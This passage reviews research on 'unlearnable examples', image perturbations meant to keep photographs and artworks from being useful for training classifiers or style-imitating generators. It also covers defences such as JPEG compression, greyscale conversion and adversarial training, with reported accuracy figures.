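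If the noise works by giving the learner an easy clue, a deep network may be unnecessary for making it. Liu and colleagues use a linear classifier $f$ instead. They train it on the clean images and then search for a perturbation δ that lowers

$$\lambda\, L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(\delta),\, y\big) + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta),\, \text{uniform}\big)$$

The first term is low when the linear model can predict the label from the perturbation alone. The second is low when the model scores all classes equally on $x-\delta$, the image with the perturbation subtracted. With λ set to 0.9, the first term counts for much more than the second. The published image is $x-\delta$.

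Subtracting a pattern that indicates "cat" from every cat picture lowers the linear model's score for "cat". It also changes all the cat pictures in the same way, so a new model can fit the labels by treating that change as a sign of "cat", the reverse of what the linear model learned. Like loss-lowering noise, the method creates an easy clue to the label, but it raises the crafting model's loss.

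Making the perturbations for CIFAR-10 takes about 40 seconds. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images reached 12.77% clean accuracy, compared with 92.11% when trained on clean images. The other four architectures reached between 14% and 21%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 66.00% to 2.26%.

Liu and colleagues tested what the network had learned by adding perturbations from the training set to unrelated test images. The network predicted the perturbation's label 96.36% of the time, so the images themselves had almost no effect on its predictions.

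They also propose a broader explanation, that unlearnable examples work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. As evidence, they report that networks trained on partly perturbed data lose more accuracy under FGSM, an attack that works best when the loss is close to linear. With half the CIFAR-10 images perturbed, accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 1/255 was 45.33%, compared with 59.69% for a network trained only on the clean half. But a network that relies on fragile patterns would also be easier to fool, whether or not it had become more linear. The explanation also fits poorly with the autoregressive perturbations of Sandoval-Segura's group, which badly harm the models trained on them even though a linear model can't match most of the perturbations to their labels.

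### When only some of the images are perturbed

A collector will often have clean images as well, either from before the owner started perturbing or from other websites. Fowl and colleagues trained networks on mixtures and compared them with networks trained on the clean part alone:

| Share of clean images | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, with perturbed rest | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, with perturbed rest |
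|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

Adding the perturbed images to clean training data makes little difference. Adding the other 45,000 CIFAR-10 images in perturbed form to 5,000 clean ones raised accuracy by 3.04 points, while adding 5,000 more clean images instead raised it by 5.6 points. By linear interpolation, the 45,000 perturbed images were worth about 2,700 clean ones, and probably fewer, because the first additional images usually help the most. Liu and colleagues similarly estimated that 45,000 images with their own perturbations were worth fewer than 5,000 clean ones.

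This result is reasonable for an owner who wants to publish photographs without contributing to someone's model. But it gives a collector little reason to avoid perturbed images, since they do almost no harm when mixed with clean ones. A network trained on only 40% of the clean CIFAR-10 images reaches 88.56% accuracy, according to Liu and colleagues, so the owner would have to control nearly all the relevant images to ruin the model.

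Liu and colleagues explain this with gradients. Suppose a share α of the training images is perturbed, and the average gradient on perturbed images is at right angles to the average gradient on clean ones. To a first approximation, one update with learning rate η then changes the loss on the clean images by

$$-\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L_{\text{clean}}\rVert^2$$

The perturbed images make each step on the clean data smaller, but they don't push it in a wrong direction. When 90% of the images are perturbed, each update makes a tenth of the usual progress, and longer training can make up for that.

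In practice the gradients can't be exactly at right angles, because the model evidently still learns something useful from the underlying images. When Liu and colleagues added perturbed images to a clean tenth of the dataset, accuracy rose from 68.78% to 74.81%. Adding them to a clean half raised it from 87.69% to 89.73%.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) try to make perturbed images impair training even when mixed with unperturbed ones, in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier on a given distribution of data. If 70% of the pictures that look a certain way are cats and 30% are dogs, the best classifier labels them all "cat" and is wrong 30% of the time.

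They estimate this error by taking a vote on each image's label from the labels of the other images in the dataset, with more weight for similar images. They then use projected gradient steps to change the images, within the budget, to make the votes more evenly split. In an example with two classes of points on a plane, the estimated error rose by 28%, to 0.1832.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, half the training images were perturbed. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.16% accuracy. Adding images perturbed by existing methods raised accuracy to 92.51%, but adding images perturbed by the new method instead gave 69.68%. The drop is much larger than the gradient argument can explain, so these perturbations must push the learner in a direction that conflicts with the clean images.

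The proof is weaker than the word "provably" suggests. It shows only that the estimated Bayes error of the perturbed dataset doesn't fall if the steps are small enough. A data collector cares about the error on clean images, which can differ greatly from this estimate. The models trained by Fowl's group classified 99.99% of their perturbed training images correctly and still failed on clean ones. The error bound for the estimate also contains the factor $1/\sigma^{d/2}$, where σ sets how similar two images must be to influence each other and $d$ is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.5, the factor is about 10⁴⁶², too large for any dataset to offset.

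A collector who can recognise the perturbed half can discard it and bring the model's accuracy back to 91.16%. That would still keep the owner's images out of training, but they would no longer lower its accuracy.

### Protecting a single person's face

Protection is more promising for face recognition, because each person is a separate class. If someone perturbs all of their own photographs, the collector has no clean images of that class, however many clean photographs of other people it has. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues perturbed a single ordinary class, accuracy fell mainly on that class.

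Fowl and colleagues tested this on WebFace, a collection of face photographs, in the same setting as Huang and colleagues. They perturbed only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect, with a budget of 8/255. The recogniser's accuracy on these people was 86% without protection, 16% with loss-lowering noise and 8% with class-targeted PGD perturbations.

The result depends on the person controlling every photograph of themselves. If friends post unperturbed pictures under the same name, the collector has clean examples to train on. The result also applies to a recogniser that learns each person as a class. Many face recognition systems instead compare the features of two photographs, so they can recognise people whose faces were kept out of the training data.

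### Compression and other simple processing

Collectors can process the images before or during training. Liu and colleagues measured the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of processing. JPEG quality runs up to 100, and lower values mean heavier compression:

| Processing | Clean images | Loss-lowering noise | Class-targeted PGD | Linear crafting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
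| Flips and crops only | 91.45% | 24.82% | 19.11% | 12.87% |
| Mixup | 93.87% | 48.26% | 20.30% | 11.05% |
| Greyscale | 88.84% | 89.15% | 19.38% | 17.01% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 90.99% | 25.75% | 20.10% | 35.26% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 87.87% | 55.12% | 78.69% | 50.87% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 83.90% | 80.94% | 83.14% | 76.71% |

Converting the images to greyscale defeats the loss-lowering noise, so the clue this noise gives the model must lie mostly in colour differences. Greyscale barely helps against the other two methods.

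Altering perturbed images does little to restore accuracy if the perturbation's pattern survives. In tests by Fowl and colleagues, models trained on class-targeted PGD images reached about 7% accuracy without a defence. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportions, raised this only to 15.86%. Blurring gave 11.94%, and pasting a patch of one image onto another gave 10.09%.

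They also tried a training method designed for privacy, which limits how much any single image can change the weights and adds random noise to each update. This gave 24.61%. Limiting single images doesn't address the problem well, because thousands of images carry the same pattern and none needs much influence on its own.

JPEG compression works better because it discards fine detail, where most of a small perturbation lies. At quality 10, every method in the table loses most of its effect, and the PGD images are almost as useful for training as clean images compressed the same way. However, compression this heavy also limits the accuracy the collector can reach, since even clean images then give 83.90% instead of about 91%.

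Owners can design perturbations that survive some compression. When images carrying the artificial class-wide patterns from Yu's group were compressed at quality 30, a model trained on them reached 40.20% accuracy, compared with 84.01% for the PGD images. At quality 10, accuracy with the class-wide patterns rose to 79.34%. An owner could also include compression in the attack, as Fowl's group did with crops and flips, but the collector would still choose the compression settings afterwards.

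### Why adversarial training works

Adversarial training was the most effective defence in the tests by Fowl and colleagues. It raised accuracy on class-targeted PGD images to 83.01%.

Tao and colleagues give a short argument for why it should work against any perturbation. Let $x$ be the original image and $x'$ the published one. They differ by no more than the owner's budget, so the original lies within that same distance of the published image. If the collector trains with a budget at least as large, the attack on $x'$ searches a region that includes $x$, and therefore

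$$L(\theta, x, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x'+\delta, y)$$

Adversarial training lowers the right-hand side of the inequality, which is an upper limit on the loss for the original image. The inequality holds for every classifier and every way of making the perturbations. The argument also assumes that training finds the worst perturbation, which PGD does only approximately, and that success on the training images carries over to new ones.

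PGD training removed nearly all the effect of the perturbations in experiments by Tao and colleagues, who perturbed CIFAR-10 in six ways with a budget of 8/255. Ordinary training on the perturbed datasets gave between 9.40% and 61.35% clean accuracy, while PGD training gave between 82.84% and 86.74%, close to the 85.18% it gave on the clean dataset. Adding random noise of the same size during training did little to restore accuracy in most cases.

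The inequality requires the collector's budget to match the owner's, but a smaller one often works better in practice. When the owner's ℓ2 budget was 0.5, Tao and colleagues got the best results with a training budget of about 0.25 against image-by-image perturbations and 0.4 against class-wide ones made with a network. For class-wide random patterns, 0.1 was enough. Liu and colleagues found something similar for their perturbations of 8/255:

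| Training budget | Clean images | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 88.31% | 78.15% |
| 4/255 | 86.41% | 83.36% |
| 8/255 | 80.59% | 79.25% |
| 16/255 | 60.15% | 58.23% |

A budget of 4/255 evidently weakens the clue enough, while a larger budget also makes the real features harder to learn. The collector doesn't know the owner's budget, but can train models with several budgets and test each model on a few clean images.

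The shape of the perturbations allowed in adversarial training matters as well as their size. Tao and colleagues show this with a two-class dataset in which every image has a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 picture. Ordinary networks use only the digit. When the researchers replaced the digits at random, a VGG-16 scored 49.1%, about the same as guessing. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on the whole image barely changed the score, to 51.6%. When they let the attack change the digit completely but not the picture, accuracy rose to 91.2%. A collector who knows where the clue is can therefore keep a network from relying on it, even if the clue is far larger than the usual budget.

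However, adversarial training takes extra computation, and Fowl and colleagues point out that it cuts a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet from 76.13% to 47.91%. Liu and colleagues call it a practical victory for the owner if a collector has to accept such drawbacks to undo 40 seconds of work. But heavy compression gives about the same accuracy on the class-targeted PGD images with a tiny fraction of the computation, so a collector of small pictures like these would rarely need adversarial training.

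### Noise designed to survive adversarial training

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) tries to defeat adversarial training by adding an attack to the alternating method. It explains the failure of ordinary loss-lowering noise by the fact that an attack can still raise the loss on the protected images, so a learner that trains on attacked copies has something left to learn. The new noise has to keep the loss low even after an attack:

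$$\min_\theta \; \text{average of } \min_{\delta\in S}\; \max_{\delta'\in S'} L(\theta, x+\delta+\delta', y)$$

Here δ is the owner's noise and $\delta'$ is the perturbation that the collector's training will add.

This noise can protect images only from a collector whose training budget is smaller than the owner's. If the collector's budget is at least as large, the inequality of Tao and colleagues guarantees a low loss on the original image whenever the loss on attacked copies of the published image is low. Noise that met its objective perfectly would then help the learner classify the clean training images.

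This noise is also slow to make, taking Liu and colleagues about 15 hours for CIFAR-10. Making it resist one defence seems to have made it less resistant to another, JPEG compression. Even light compression, at quality 90, raised the learner's accuracy to 67.21%, while the older loss-lowering noise still held it to 25.75%.

### Pretrained learners and other tasks

Most of these experiments train a network from random weights, but many developers start with one already trained on other images. That network has detectors for things like ears and wheels. If a developer freezes it and trains only a new last layer, a perturbation can mislead the new layer only by changing the features the frozen network computes from the image.

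Pretraining is not a complete defence, though. PGD perturbations often transfer between ordinary networks, so they may well change a pretrained network's features. If the collector then trains all the weights, the network could still learn the clue. An adversarially trained network should be a safer starting point, since small perturbations barely change its features.

Perturbations can also disrupt training that doesn't use class labels. Tao and colleagues made perturbations for a network that learns by predicting how far each picture has been rotated. The perturbations badly disrupted this training, and the network learned features that were poor for classification. Adversarial training again reduced the damage. But Tao and colleagues designed the perturbations for this particular kind of training, and most data owners couldn't know in advance which kind would be used.

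Ye and colleagues tested whether protected images are also useless for tasks other than classification. They trained one network on Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes, to do four tasks at once: classify the scene, find key points, estimate depth and divide the picture into regions. The perturbations had about as little effect as random noise on all four tasks, including scene classification, which they were best suited to disrupt.

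Much of this makes sense if the perturbation is a clue to a label. A pattern that indicates "kitchen" doesn't indicate how far away each pixel is, so a network still has to use the picture itself to estimate depth. The failure on scene classification is more surprising. Ye and colleagues suggest that tasks trained together conflict, and that the perturbations are more fragile than the picture's own features. They also tried making loss-lowering noise for several tasks at once, with little success. The evidence comes from one dataset, but an owner who publishes a photograph can't control which task a collector will use it for.

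They argue that test accuracy is a poor measure of protection and propose one based on the network's weights. For the weights $\theta_l$ of one layer, it measures how much a small change $v$ can alter the training loss:

$$\text{SAL}(\theta_l) = \max_{\lVert v\rVert \le \epsilon} \big|L(\theta_l+v) - L(\theta_l)\big|$$

They count weights as "learnable" if this value is above a threshold taken from a network trained on clean images. The "unlearnable distance" is the average number of learnable weights when training on protected images, divided by the number when training on clean ones. A lower unlearnable distance means better protection, despite the name.

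On CIFAR-10, the loss-lowering noise scored 0.187 and the class-targeted PGD images scored 1.639. Ye and colleagues conclude that PGD images aren't truly unlearnable, because the network still learns from them but gets wrong results. This fits the last-layer experiments by Sandoval-Segura's group, in which a network trained on PGD images learned much more useful features than one trained on loss-lowering noise. An owner who worries that a collector will reuse the features might therefore prefer the loss-lowering noise.

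However, the distance gives some odd results as a general measure. A lower score should mean better protection. Yet on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, five of six methods scored above 1, although all of them had held test accuracy to 5% or less. Adversarial training, the defence that restores accuracy, lowered the score of the loss-lowering noise from 0.187 to 0.120. Test accuracy is still the better guide to whether a collector can build a working classifier.

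### Artists' cloaks

Artists face a different kind of training, in which someone trains an existing image generator on a few of their pictures so that it imitates their style. Glaze, a tool that Shan, Cryan and colleagues at the University of Chicago presented in 2023, adds a perturbation, or "cloak", that makes the generator's internal representation of a picture resemble that of a picture in another style. A generator trained on the cloaked pictures should then learn the wrong style. Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). They asked people to judge the imitations and found that simple methods, such as adding noise to a picture and then enlarging it with an existing program, were enough to produce convincing ones. Cloaks may still stop someone who doesn't try to remove them.

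### Published images can't be updated

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues make a more general objection in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). The owner chooses a perturbation once, but the collector can keep the image and wait for a better training method. To keep protecting the image, the perturbation would have to work against every method invented later. Huang and colleagues also assume that owners can't change their images after releasing them. A website can replace the copy it displays, but not the copies that others have already downloaded.

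The evidence so far supports the objection. Adversarial training was already available to collectors when the first large group of these methods appeared in 2021, and researchers later found that converting images to greyscale or compressing them as JPEGs removes some of the perturbations with little computation. The inequality of Tao and colleagues applies to future perturbations too. If a perturbation is small enough to leave the picture looking the same, a collector can in principle counter it with adversarial training, provided they accept the loss of accuracy.

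Perturbing images can still be useful if it only delays their use for training. A company that wants a model this year can't wait for a better defence against the perturbation, and some photographs become less useful with age. A collector who scrapes millions of pictures may not bother to compress them all heavily just because a few are perturbed, especially if compression makes the rest less useful. Some methods process a whole dataset in under a minute, so perturbing photographs that someone was going to publish anyway takes very little effort. People are at risk if they trust the perturbation to protect them and so publish photographs they would otherwise have kept private.
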